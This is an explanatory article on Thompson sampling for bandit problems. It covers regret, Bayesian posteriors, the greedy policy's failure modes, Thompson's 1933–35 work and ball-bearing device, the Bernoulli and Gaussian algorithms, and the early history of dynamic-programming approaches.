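# Thompson sampling: why drawing one posterior sample and acting on it works without an explicit objective

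## The bandit problem, posterior beliefs and regret

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. Before each choice, the user draws one random guess at the payoffs from a probability distribution fitted to the results so far, then takes the option that would be best if the guess were true. William R. Thompson proposed the rule in *Biometrika* in 1933. He had medical trials in mind, and thought it cruel to keep allotting treatments blindly while evidence mounted that one of them worked better (Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms*). Researchers largely ignored the rule until about 2010, but it is now common in industry. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the rule's users.

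Thompson did not derive the rule by solving an optimisation problem, but it does well in experiments, and since 2012 mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for it. Judging the several explanations for this success requires understanding the problem the rule addresses and the usual measure of performance on it.

### The problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses among K options, called arms. Pulling arm k yields a random reward whose mean θ_k is fixed but unknown to the player. In each round, the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. This limited feedback makes the problem difficult, because a player who saw all K rewards could learn about every arm no matter which one they pulled.

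The bandit problem takes its name from old slang for a slot machine. In the 1950s, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how animals and people learn, first with mice in a T-shaped maze and then with people at a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown payoffs.

Bernoulli rewards are the simplest kind. They are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so an arm's mean reward is its probability of success. The arms might be treatments in a medical trial, with a reward of 1 for a recovery, or advertisements on a website, with a reward of 1 for a click. Gaussian rewards, the other standard case, follow a bell curve around the mean.

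A policy is a rule that chooses the next arm from what the player has observed so far, meaning the earlier pulls and their rewards. It may also use a random number generator, as Thompson sampling does. The number of pulls is the horizon, T. Researchers score a policy by its regret, a notion that Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, trace to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins. Regret is the expected reward that the player loses over T pulls compared with always pulling the best arm:

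$$R_T(\theta) \;=\; T\,\max_k \theta_k \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_{A_t}\Big] \;=\; \sum_{k}\big(\max_j \theta_j-\theta_k\big)\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$$

Here A_t is the arm the player pulls in round t, and N_k(T) is the number of times the player has pulled arm k by the end. The expectation averages over the random rewards and any randomness in the policy, while the means θ stay fixed. The second form, which is often easier to use, multiplies each inferior arm's shortfall by the expected number of times the player pulls it.

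Regret compares a policy with someone who knew the best arm from the start, which no policy can match on every problem. People look at how regret grows with T. A policy that keeps losing a fixed amount per round has regret proportional to T, or linear regret. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that, for Bernoulli arms, some policies have worst-case regret of order √T, and no policy can improve on that order. At T = 10,000 the square root is 100, whereas losing 0.2 in every round gives a regret of 2,000.

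### Prior, posterior and the greedy policy

Nothing so far involves beliefs. A Bayesian player adds them by treating the unknown means as random quantities with a probability distribution. The distribution before any pull is the prior, π₀. A uniform prior on a success probability, for instance, makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The distribution after t pulls is the posterior, π_t, and Bayes' rule gives it:

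$$\pi_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\theta)\,\prod_{s=1}^{t} p\big(x_s \mid \theta_{A_s}\big)$$

To compute the posterior, the player multiplies the prior weight of each candidate value of the means by the probability of the observed rewards x₁, …, x_t under that candidate, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the prior treats the arms as independent, pulling one arm changes only that arm's posterior.

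For a Bernoulli arm with a uniform prior, the posterior mean after s successes in n pulls is (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, moves to 2/3 after one success or 1/3 after one failure, and approaches the observed success rate as pulls accumulate.

The greedy policy always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. This is optimal in the last round, when only the immediate reward matters, but it can perform badly in earlier rounds.

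### A case where the greedy policy gets stuck

Suppose there are two arms. The player knows that the first pays 0.4 on average. The second is new, and the player has a uniform prior on its success probability, which is actually 0.6. A player who knew this would do best to pull the new arm every time.

The greedy policy pulls the new arm first because its prior mean of 0.5 is higher than the known arm's 0.4. With probability 0.4 that pull fails. The new arm's posterior mean then drops to 1/3, below 0.4, and the player switches to the known arm. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the new one, so the new arm's posterior mean stays at 1/3 and the player never tries it again. This loses an average of 0.2 successes per round, or about 200 over a thousand rounds.

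A failure on the first pull is the most common way for the greedy policy to get stuck on the wrong arm, but not the only one. One success followed by three failures also brings the posterior mean to 1/3, and some longer sequences have the same effect. In total, the probability that the greedy policy ends up on the wrong arm permanently is about 0.49 (if ties go to the new arm). Settling permanently on one arm, with a positive probability that it is not the best, is called incomplete learning.

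A player exploits by pulling the arm that currently looks best, and explores by pulling one that looks worse in order to learn about it. After the failed pull, trying the new arm once more lowers the expected reward for that round by 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067. But the new arm still has a 0.36 posterior probability of being better than the known one, and if it is, the average difference is 0.2. A player who could find out the truth would therefore gain an average of 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 in every remaining round. With hundreds of rounds to go, giving up 0.067 once for a share of that gain is plainly worthwhile.

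### Regret averaged over the prior

All of this took the true mean to be 0.6. A player who does not know the mean may prefer to judge a policy by its average performance over all the values that the prior allows. That is the Bayesian regret:

$$BR_T \;=\; \int R_T(\theta)\,d\pi_0(\theta)$$

In the example, a new arm with mean θ fails on its first pull with probability 1 − θ. Abandoning it then adds θ − 0.4 to the regret in each later round if θ is above 0.4. Averaging the product of this probability and the added regret over the uniform prior gives 0.036 per round from first-pull failures alone, so the greedy policy's Bayesian regret is linear too.

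Once the prior is fixed, a policy's Bayesian regret is a single number. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, point out that minimising it is then a well-defined optimisation problem, and in that sense only a matter of computation. The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which is usually intractable to compute. Ordinary regret depends on the true values of the means, so the aim is a policy that does well for all possible values.

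Lattimore and Szepesvári stress that low regret at every θ guarantees low Bayesian regret, but low Bayesian regret need not mean low regret at the particular θ the player faces. The average can hide a bad result at means to which the prior gives little weight. If the prior puts all its weight on one set of means, for example, the greedy policy and Thompson sampling both have zero Bayesian regret, since they always pull the arm that is best under those means. But if the prior is wrong about which arm is best, no amount of data will shift the posterior, and the actual regret is linear.

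*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes how regret depends on the prior in a problem with two arms and two candidate sets of means. Let p be the prior probability of the true candidate. When p is small, regret can reach the order of √(T/p), so a prior that makes the truth a hundred times less likely can make regret about ten times larger. When p is close to 1, regret is at most of order √((1 − p)T). Both are milder than the linear regret that follows when the prior rules out the truth altogether.

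Even with a reasonable prior, regret for fixed means differs in its details from regret averaged over the prior. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with means fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then with new means drawn from a uniform prior in every run. Per-round regret with the fixed means was generally lower early on, because confusing such similar arms adds little regret, and higher later, because telling them apart takes a long time.

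### How general the failure is

Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, proves that the greedy policy's problem in this example is general. He studies recommendation sites. If every diner reads all the past reviews and picks the restaurant that looks best, the diners together carry out the greedy policy, and a good restaurant may stay empty. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, he shows that the probability that the greedy policy never tries the second arm is at least the difference between the prior means.

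The proof tracks the posterior expectation of θ₁ − θ₂, the lead of the first arm. New data move this lead up or down, but its expected change is zero, since a Bayesian cannot expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. Its average at the first pull of the second arm (or at the horizon, if that pull never comes) therefore still equals the prior difference. The greedy policy first pulls the second arm only when the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the whole positive average must come from the runs that never pull it. Since the lead cannot exceed 1, the probability of those runs is at least the prior difference. Slivkins also shows that the Bayesian regret is linear in T if the priors are independent and rule out no value between 0 and 1.

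Early good luck on a poor arm harms a greedy player as much as early bad luck on a good one. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two pulls, its posterior mean rises to 3/4 while the untried arms stay at 1/2. Further pulls bring its estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 1/2, so the greedy player keeps choosing it. Over ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each, the average loss per round approached zero under Thompson sampling but not under the greedy policy.

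Still, the greedy policy can perform well, which matters when comparing it with Thompson sampling. Its chance of getting stuck on a worse arm can be small. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the example of two Bernoulli arms with means 0.9 and 0.1, where the greedy policy misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, the chance that the good arm fails on its first pull and the bad one succeeds. The same paper notes that the greedy policy can have sublinear Bayesian regret when there are many arms.

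Changing the starting estimates also helps a great deal. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy policy for Bernoulli arms that scores each arm by (s + α)/(n + β), as if it had already produced α successes in β pulls. With α = 4 and β = 5, the new arm in the example above would still score 4/6 after a failed first pull, and the player would stay with it. Their analysis splits regret into a linear part, from runs that settle on the wrong arm, and a one-off part, from the time taken to abandon bad arms. Larger values of α and β shrink the linear part exponentially but raise the one-off part. With α and β tuned, the greedy policy matched or beat Thompson sampling across their experiments. It can still settle on the wrong arm permanently, so on a long enough horizon its regret exceeds that of any policy with sublinear regret, but a trial with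 a fixed and modest number of patients may end before then.

### What a pull is worth

The direct way to decide when to explore is to calculate the expected total reward of each plan. If two rounds remain after the failed pull in the example, staying with the known arm yields 0.8 in expectation. Trying the new arm succeeds with probability 1/3, in which case its posterior mean rises to 1/2 and the player stays with it; otherwise the player goes back to the known arm. The expected total from trying is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.77, so staying is better. With three rounds left, the two plans tie at 1.2. With four left, trying the new arm is better, with an expected total of 1.64 against 1.6.

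The value of the pull thus depends on how many rounds remain and on the choices and results that could follow. Lattimore and Szepesvári calculate it by working backwards from the last round. For one known and one unknown Bernoulli arm, the computation grows with the square of the horizon, which is manageable, but with several unknown arms it soon becomes impractical. A pull changes what the player will know in later rounds but not the arms' reward distributions, so the planning has to cover possible future posteriors.

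Thompson sampling skips all of this. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, remark that the rule has the whole posterior available but uses it only to draw a single sample, on which the player acts greedily. The rule uses neither the horizon nor any estimate of what a pull will teach the player. After the failed pull in the example, the draw for the new arm exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.36, so the player tries that arm again with that probability, whether one round remains or a million. With one round left, trying it only lowers the expected reward. With a million left, it saves the player from the trap, because the same chance recurs every round until the player tries the arm again. The puzzle is why this frequency balances immediate and later rewards so well when nobody chose it for its effect on later rewards.

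## 1933: Thompson's rule for Bernoulli and Gaussian rewards

Thompson gave a reason for that frequency, but it concerned only the next patient. *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933) compares two treatments with unknown success rates. Most of the paper derives a formula for the probability that one treatment is better, given the results so far. The allocation rule then uses that probability.

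### Acting on meagre data

Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, wanted an alternative to collecting many observations before analysing any of them. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the main passage, in which he saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when someone has to act before more can arrive. Because any number of observations can be criticised as too few, Thompson looked for ways to act on evidence as it comes in. He expected the problem to matter most where data accumulate slowly or the individuals treated are valuable.

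He gave each treatment a uniform prior. Suppose treatment i has had s_i successes and f_i failures in n_i patients. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, restate his formula for the posterior probability that treatment 2 is better:

$$P(\theta_2>\theta_1\mid \text{data})=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{s_2}\binom{s_1+s_2-i}{s_1}\binom{f_1+f_2+1+i}{f_1}}{\binom{n_1+n_2+2}{n_1+1}}$$

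The symbol with a above b in brackets is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If treatment 1 has failed once and treatment 2 has succeeded once, the numerator is 2 + 3 = 5 and the denominator is 6. After just these two patients, the probability that treatment 2 is better is 5/6, so Thompson would give it to five-sixths of the next patients.

It is not quite clear whether Thompson meant a random choice. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), notes that Thompson spoke of fixing the fraction of individuals who get each treatment until more evidence comes in, not of assigning each individual to a treatment with that probability. The randomised clinical trial did not appear until more than a decade later. Thompson also conceded that the scheme was not the best possible, and claimed only that it might bring "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed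 to the inferior treatment".

### Why the share equals the probability

Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, explains that he wanted the share of patients on treatment 1 to rise gradually with P, the probability that treatment 1 is better. He did not want to treat both options alike up to some point and then drop one completely. The share is written f(P), and Q = 1 − P is the probability that treatment 2 is better.

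The next patient can end up on the wrong treatment in two ways. Treatment 1 is the worse one and the patient gets it, with probability Q·f(P), or treatment 2 is the worse one and the patient gets that, with probability P·(1 − f(P)). Thompson asked for these two risks to be equal, which leaves only one possible share:

$$Q\,f(P)=P\,\big(1-f(P)\big)\;\Longrightarrow\; f(P)\,(P+Q)=P\;\Longrightarrow\; f(P)=P$$

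Thompson's rule equalises the two risks but does not minimise their total, which is 2PQ. For probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, the total is 0.28. Giving every patient the treatment that is more likely to be better would lower it to 0.17, and an equal split would raise it to 0.5. Since 2PQ is never below the smaller of P and Q, Thompson would have chosen a different rule if he had wanted to minimise the next patient's chance of a wrong assignment. His condition has an appealing symmetry, but it does not account for future patients, who are the only reason to accept the extra risk.

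### A box of ball bearings

Working out the formula by hand took a great deal of arithmetic, so in 1935 Thompson used a home-made machine to avoid it. He bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangular tray and filled it with ball bearings, bright ones for treatment 1 and ones dulled with copper sulphate for treatment 2. He started with one ball for each treatment and added another each time a patient received that treatment. For each new patient he shuffled the balls, let them line up along the long side of the tray and read them from left to right. The patient got treatment 1 if f₁ + 1 bright balls appeared before f₂ + 1 dull ones.

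In the earlier example with two patients, treatment 1 has failed once, so it has two bright balls and is chosen only if both come before the first dull ball. Treatment 2 has succeeded once and has two dull balls. The first two balls in the line are both bright with probability 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, which equals the share the formula gives treatment 1.

Thompson proved the match by algebra, but a more visual argument also shows that the box draws a sample from the posterior. If n₁ + 1 bright points and n₂ + 1 dull points are scattered at random between 0 and 1, the position of the (f₁ + 1)th bright point from the left follows the posterior for treatment 1's failure probability, and the position of the (f₂ + 1)th dull point follows the posterior for treatment 2's. The treatment whose point lies further left has the lower sampled failure probability, so it is the better one under that draw. Only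 the order of the points matters for this comparison, so a shuffled row of balls works as well as points on a line. Each shuffle amounts to one draw from the posterior, and Thompson acted on it. He had therefore built Thompson sampling in the modern sense in 1935, with the random draw included.

Thompson tested the rule on imaginary patients. He fixed both treatments' failure rates, used them to generate each outcome by chance, and chose treatments as if he did not know the rates. The table gives his counts of patients on the worse treatment. The last two columns convert these counts into regret, which here is the number of patients on the worse treatment times the gap between the failure rates.

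| Failure rates (worse, better) | Patients per run | Patients on the worse treatment, run by run | Average regret | Regret of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 20 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 1, 1/2 | 40 | 5, 9, 7, 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1/2, 0 | 40 | 6, 2, 3, 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 100 | 3, 4 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 1, 3/4 | 100 | 14, 10 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 3/4, 1/2 | 100 | 23, 14 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
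| 1/2, 1/4 | 100 | 10, 13 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 1/4, 0 | 100 | 4, 6 | 1.3 | 12.5 |

Thompson also tried some runs with a deliberately unfavourable start, which can leave a greedy player stuck permanently. He was pleased at how quickly the box shifted back to the better treatment.

Thompson's 22 runs are short, and the failure rates in each differ by at least 25 percentage points. Real treatments are usually much closer together. Sokolova and colleagues put the typical benefit of drugs that reach the last stage of testing at a few percentage points. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) warns that the rule favours the better treatment on average but can also carry a higher risk than equal randomisation of assigning patients to the inferior one, particularly when effects are small. Thompson's runs are too few, and the differences in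 failure rates too large, to test for that.

The 1935 paper also extends the method to any number of treatments. Each treatment has its own kind of ball, and the patient gets the treatment whose count first reaches its number of failures plus one. The scattered-points argument works for any number of kinds, so the box picks each treatment with exactly the posterior probability that it is best.

Thompson did not see this. He calculated the chance of picking a treatment by multiplying its probabilities of beating each rival, and rightly said he could not claim that the product was the probability of being best. Multiplying treats the comparisons as independent, but they aren't, because the same treatment takes part in all of them. With three untried treatments, the product gives each one 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which adds up to only 3/4, while the shuffled box correctly picks each with probability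 1/3.

### One draw is probability matching

The same equivalence holds for any rewards and any prior. Let θ′ be one draw of the unknown means from the posterior, and let the player pull the arm that is best under θ′. Then

$$P(A_t=k\mid\text{data})=P\big(\theta'_k>\theta'_j\text{ for all }j\neq k\mid\text{data}\big)$$
$$\phantom{P(A_t=k\mid\text{data})}=P\big(\theta_k>\theta_j\text{ for all }j\neq k\mid\text{data}\big)$$

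The first line restates how the player chooses. The second line holds because, given the data, the draw θ′ and the true means θ have the same distribution (and ties have probability zero when the posterior is continuous). The right-hand side is the posterior probability that arm k is best, so the player pulls arm k with that probability, which is called probability matching.

A single posterior draw lets the player choose each arm with the right probability without computing that probability. There is a formula for it with two Bernoulli arms, but with twenty arms, or arms whose payoffs are related, computing it may require a difficult integral. Sokolova and colleagues note that advances in Bayesian computation have made probability matching easy to carry out for almost any distribution of payoffs.

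Averaging thousands of draws instead of taking one would make the player nearly greedy, because the average approaches the posterior mean. In the earlier example, with a known arm at 0.4 and a new arm that has failed once, a single draw for the new arm exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.36. The average of ten draws exceeds it with probability about 0.18, and the average of a hundred with probability about 0.003. More draws would give a better estimate of the new arm's posterior mean, which is 1/3, but would also make the player more likely to abandon the arm.

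Taking a vote among many draws would not help either, because the new arm wins in about 36% of them and would lose nearly every large vote. The player explores because a single draw can be far from the posterior mean, and combining many draws removes that variation.

A draw from the posterior is a guess at an arm's mean, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing it with a guess at the next reward. Suppose one arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 pulls and another 400 times. Under Thompson sampling, the second arm has practically no chance of being pulled, because its posterior draws are close to 0.4 and the first arm's are close to 0.6. If the player instead simulated one success or failure for each arm and broke ties with a coin, the second arm would win 40% of the time. That figure would not fall as data accumulated, so regret would grow linearly.

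### The algorithm for Bernoulli rewards

For rewards of 0 or 1, the convenient way to describe beliefs is the beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\,a-1}(1-\theta)^{\,b-1}$$

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. The mean is a/(a + b), and the distribution narrows as a + b grows. A success has probability θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which raises a by 1. A failure multiplies it by 1 − θ, which raises b by 1. The posterior is therefore always another beta distribution, and the player only has to keep two numbers for each arm. In each round:

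1. For every arm k, draw θ′_k from Beta(a_k, b_k).
2. Pull the arm with the largest draw.
3. If the reward is 1, add 1 to that arm's a. If it is 0, add 1 to its b. Leave the other arms alone.

The greedy policy differs only in the first step, where it uses the mean a_k/(a_k + b_k) in place of a draw.

The parameters also give a simple way to include past experience. Sokolova and colleagues cite a 1965 proposal by the statisticians Novick and Grizzle to express a prior as a number of imaginary earlier patients. Starting from a uniform distribution, m earlier patients with z successes give Beta(z + 1, m − z + 1). With 20 earlier patients and 8 successes, the prior is Beta(9, 13). One further failure then lowers the mean only from 0.41 to 0.39, compared with a drop from 0.50 to 0.33 under the uniform prior.

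Here is the method at work on two arms with uniform priors. The first pull is equally likely to be either arm. Say the player pulls arm 1 and it fails, then pulls arm 2 and it succeeds. The beliefs are now Beta(1, 2) for arm 1 and Beta(2, 1) for arm 2. A draw from Beta(1, 2) is below x with probability 2x − x², and the density of Beta(2, 1) at x is 2x, so the probability that arm 2 has the larger draw is

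$$\int_0^1 2x\,(2x-x^2)\,dx=\tfrac{4}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{6}$$

This agrees with Thompson's formula and with his box. The greedy policy would always pull arm 2. Suppose Thompson sampling also pulls arm 2. A success, which has posterior probability 2/3, changes the belief about arm 2 to Beta(3, 1) and raises the probability of pulling it next to 0.9. A failure changes the belief to Beta(2, 2) and lowers that probability to 0.7. The average of 0.9 and 0.7, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure, is again 5/6. This follows from the property of Bayesian beliefs used in Slivkins's proof in the previous section.

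If the new arm starts with n failures and no successes, the player's belief about it is Beta(1, n + 1), and a draw from that belief exceeds the known arm's rate of 0.4 with probability 0.6 to the power n + 1. After one failure the player waits about 3 rounds on average before trying the arm again, after three failures about 8, after five 21, and after ten 276. The waits grow longer, but the player always tries the arm again eventually. If the new arm's true rate is 0.6, it starts with five failures only about once in a hundred times, and the player then spends a few dozen rounds on the weaker arm.

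The exploratory pulls also go to arms that could still be the best. Russo and colleagues describe a player with uniform priors and three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. The second and third arms have similar posterior means, 0.40 and 0.43, but the player is almost sure of the second arm's success rate and knows very little about the third's. Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

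A common alternative, ε-greedy, usually follows the greedy policy but picks an arm at random with a small probability ε. Its random pulls are equally likely to choose the second arm and the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. The waste grows with more arms.

### The algorithm for Gaussian rewards

For rewards that follow a bell curve, the player describes the belief about each arm's mean by a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s², written N(m, s²). The rewards themselves vary around the arm's true mean with variance σ², which the player is assumed to know. The update is simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Qu and colleagues set out the steps:

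1. For every arm k, draw θ′_k from N(m_k, s_k²).
2. Pull the arm with the largest draw.
3. Observe the reward x and update that arm's belief:

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\qquad m_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{new}}^2\left(\frac{m}{s^2}+\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The new belief's precision is the sum of the old belief's precision and the reward's. The new mean is the average of the old mean and the reward, weighted by their precisions, so it moves further towards the reward when the old belief is less precise.

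With two arms the pull probability has a short formula. The difference between the two draws, θ′₁ − θ′₂, is itself Gaussian, with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². The player pulls arm 1 when the difference is positive, which happens with probability

$$P(A=1\mid\text{data})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Only the gap between the means, measured against the combined uncertainty, affects the choice.

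Suppose the beliefs are N(1.0, 0.2²) for arm 1 and N(0.8, 0.6²) for arm 2. The gap between the means is 0.2 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.63, so the ratio is 0.32 and Φ(0.32) is about 0.62. The player pulls arm 2 about 38% of the time, although its mean is lower.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and arm 2 gives a reward of 2.0. The precision of the player's belief about arm 2 rises from 2.78 to 3.78, the mean rises from 0.80 to 1.12, and the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The player now has about a 58% chance of pulling arm 2. If the reward had been −0.4, as far below the expected 0.8 as 2.0 is above it, the mean would have dropped to 0.48 and the pull probability to about 17%. A reward of 2.0 from arm 1 would have raised that arm's mean only from 1.00 to 1.04, because the player was already more certain about it.

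Sokolova and colleagues point out that in this model the posterior variance depends on the number of observations and not on their values, so arm 2's standard deviation reaches 0.2 after about 22 pulls. If the arm's mean is still 0.8 by then, the ratio is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 and the player pulls arm 2 about 24% of the time. That share falls to 8% when both standard deviations are 0.1 and to 0.2% when both are 0.05.

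Exploration ends under Thompson sampling without a schedule. The player pulls a doubtful arm because the belief about it is wide. Those pulls narrow the belief, so the player pulls the arm less often unless its rewards turn out to be good.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses neither the horizon nor a forecast of what the player will do later. In each round, the player draws from the current posterior, pulls the arm the draw favours, and discards the draw. The next round's draw may favour another arm even if the player's beliefs have barely changed.

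Ignoring how much information a pull will provide can reduce total reward. Suppose our beliefs about two Gaussian arms are N(1, 0.01²) and N(1, 1²). The formula gives each arm a probability of one half. But a player with many rounds left would do better to start with the uncertain arm, since it has the same expected reward and pulling it provides far more information.

Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how much better an arm might be. Suppose a known arm has an expected reward of 0.5, and a new Bernoulli arm has a success rate of 0 with probability 0.9. The player tries the new arm with probability 0.1 whether its success rate is otherwise 0.51 or 1.

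Suppose fifty rounds remain. In the first version, trying the arm once loses about 0.45 in expected reward, and the later gains average at most 0.05. In the second version, it loses 0.4, and the later gains average about 2.4. A player maximizing expected total reward would leave the arm alone in the first case and try it at once in the second. A player who matches the probability of being best would try the arm with the same probability in both cases.

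There is no tuning constant either, though people have added one. Sokolova and colleagues describe a version from 2007 by Thall and Wathen that raises each arm's probability of being best to a power c and then rescales the results to add up to one. With two arms this gives

$$f(P)=\frac{P^{c}}{P^{c}+Q^{c}}$$

Setting c = 1 gives Thompson sampling, c = 0 gives an equal split, and a very large c sends almost everyone to the current leader. For P = 5/6, the share is 69% at c = 1/2 and 96% at c = 2. All these versions meet Thompson's first requirements, since the share rises with P and the two shares add up to one, but only c = 1 also meets his requirement of equal risks.

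Trial designers choose c below 1 to make the allocation less variable. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* instead proposes controlling this with a prior probability that the treatments are equally good. Setting that probability to zero gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to one gives equal randomisation.

The user still has to supply a prior and, in the Gaussian case, the noise variance. The noise variance can act much like a tuning constant for exploration, though it isn't meant as one. If the user sets the noise standard deviation to 2 when it is really 1, the posterior standard deviations will be about twice as large once there are enough data. In the example above, with means of 1.0 and 0.8, that would raise the share of pulls on the second arm from 8% to 24%.

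### Decades of neglect

In 1935 Thompson wrote that, as far as he knew, his own 1933 paper was the only one in the field. Few people took it up. Jacko credits Thompson with the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem but finds that Robbins was apparently unaware of his papers when he posed the problem again in 1952. By then it had gained a reputation for being impossible. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War so much that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

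The research that followed grew into what Jacko calls three schools. Two looked for the policy with the highest expected reward, and the third put identifying the better arm first. Thompson's rule did not fit easily into either kind of work because he had admitted that it was not the best possible.

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) traces the idea of adjusting patients' treatment to accumulating results back to Thompson. But much of the later work in medical statistics used a simpler rule, which gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure, or randomised versions of that rule. Only a few influential trials used response-adaptive methods.

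The calculations were another obstacle. Thompson built his box to avoid what he called an enormous amount of them. A statistician planning a trial would also have wanted to know how often the design gives a wrong answer, which requires simulating the whole trial many times. Berry says in *Celebrating 70* that this became easy only with modern computing.

Specialists did know of the paper, which Berry and Bert Fristedt listed in the annotated bibliography of their 1985 book on bandit problems. Others arrived at the same rule independently. In 1997, J. Wyatt gave a first proof of convergence for bandits in a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, and in 2000 M. J. A. Strens applied the idea to problems in which each action also changes the situation the player faces next.

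Berry used the rule after moving to the M. D. Anderson cancer centre in 1999. He wanted trials that would adapt to their results, but the optimal bandit policies he had studied were deterministic, hard to explain and required dynamic programming. He chose a modified form of Thompson's procedure because it was easy to use and randomised patients. I-SPY 2, a large trial that matches breast cancer drugs to patients' tumour markers, uses a generalised version. Outside medicine, the rule stayed obscure until experiments around 2010 compared it with better-known methods.

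## 1952 to 2002: The Bayes-optimal solution and index policies

During the decades when few people used Thompson's rule, statisticians and mathematicians formulated the bandit problem as an optimisation problem. They stated what the player should maximise and worked out which policy does so. Thompson sampling is a different policy, and in small cases it is easy to calculate how much less reward it earns.

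### Robbins's two coins

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a player who divides n tosses between two coins of unknown bias, wins a dollar for each head, and wants the largest expected total. Robbins did not know the optimal rule, so he compared candidate rules by the player's long-run loss per toss from not knowing which coin is better.

One candidate rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. Its average loss is at most 17.2 cents per toss, which happens when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads about 59% of the time. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose an average of 50 cents per toss. But the switching rule uses only the last toss, so it never accumulates evidence about which coin is better, and its loss per toss does not shrink toward zero.

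Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss goes to zero for every pair of coins. The player schedules rounds for each coin in advance, at increasingly long intervals, and tosses that coin in those rounds regardless of earlier results. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The scheduled tosses never stop, so both averages converge to the true biases and the player cannot get stuck on the worse coin as a greedy player can. Because the scheduled tosses become rarer, the loss per toss they cause goes to zero.

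Robbins left open how thinly to spread the forced trials when the total number of trials is n, and which rule has the smallest worst-case loss for each n.

### Beliefs as states

Two 1956 papers studied the Bayesian version, in which the player maximises the expected total reward under a prior. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin wrote one, and Jacko credits them with the name "two-armed bandit". They first used it for a problem in which the player knows both success rates but not which arm has which. In that version every reward is evidence about both arms, and the greedy policy is optimal. They then let the rates themselves be unknown, which is how people now understand the problem. Richard Bellman wrote the other paper, on a "two-machine problem" with one known and one unknown success rate.

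Bellman's method was dynamic programming. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, had observed that listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the results is hopeless even for problems of moderate size. It is also unnecessary, because the decision-maker only needs a rule for what to do now in each possible state. Whatever the first decision is, the later ones must be the best possible from the state it leads to.

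In a bandit problem the state is the player's belief. Two players with the same posterior and the same number of rounds left face the same future, however they got there. For Bernoulli arms with independent beta beliefs, the state x is just the list of parameters a_k and b_k. Let V_n(x) be the highest expected total reward from n remaining rounds, and Q_n(x, k) the expected total from pulling arm k now and playing optimally afterwards. Arm k has posterior mean m_k, and its next pull succeeds with that probability, so

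$$Q_n(x,k)=m_k+m_k\,V_{n-1}(x^{k+})+(1-m_k)\,V_{n-1}(x^{k-})$$

$$V_n(x)=\max_k Q_n(x,k),\qquad V_0(x)=0$$

Here x^{k+} and x^{k−} are the beliefs after a success and a failure on arm k. This is the Bellman equation for the problem, and the player solves it backwards. With one round left, the best choice for every belief that could arise by then is the arm with the highest mean. The values of these choices determine the best choices with two rounds left, and so on back to the start. The earlier comparison of plans with two, three and four rounds left was this calculation done by hand.

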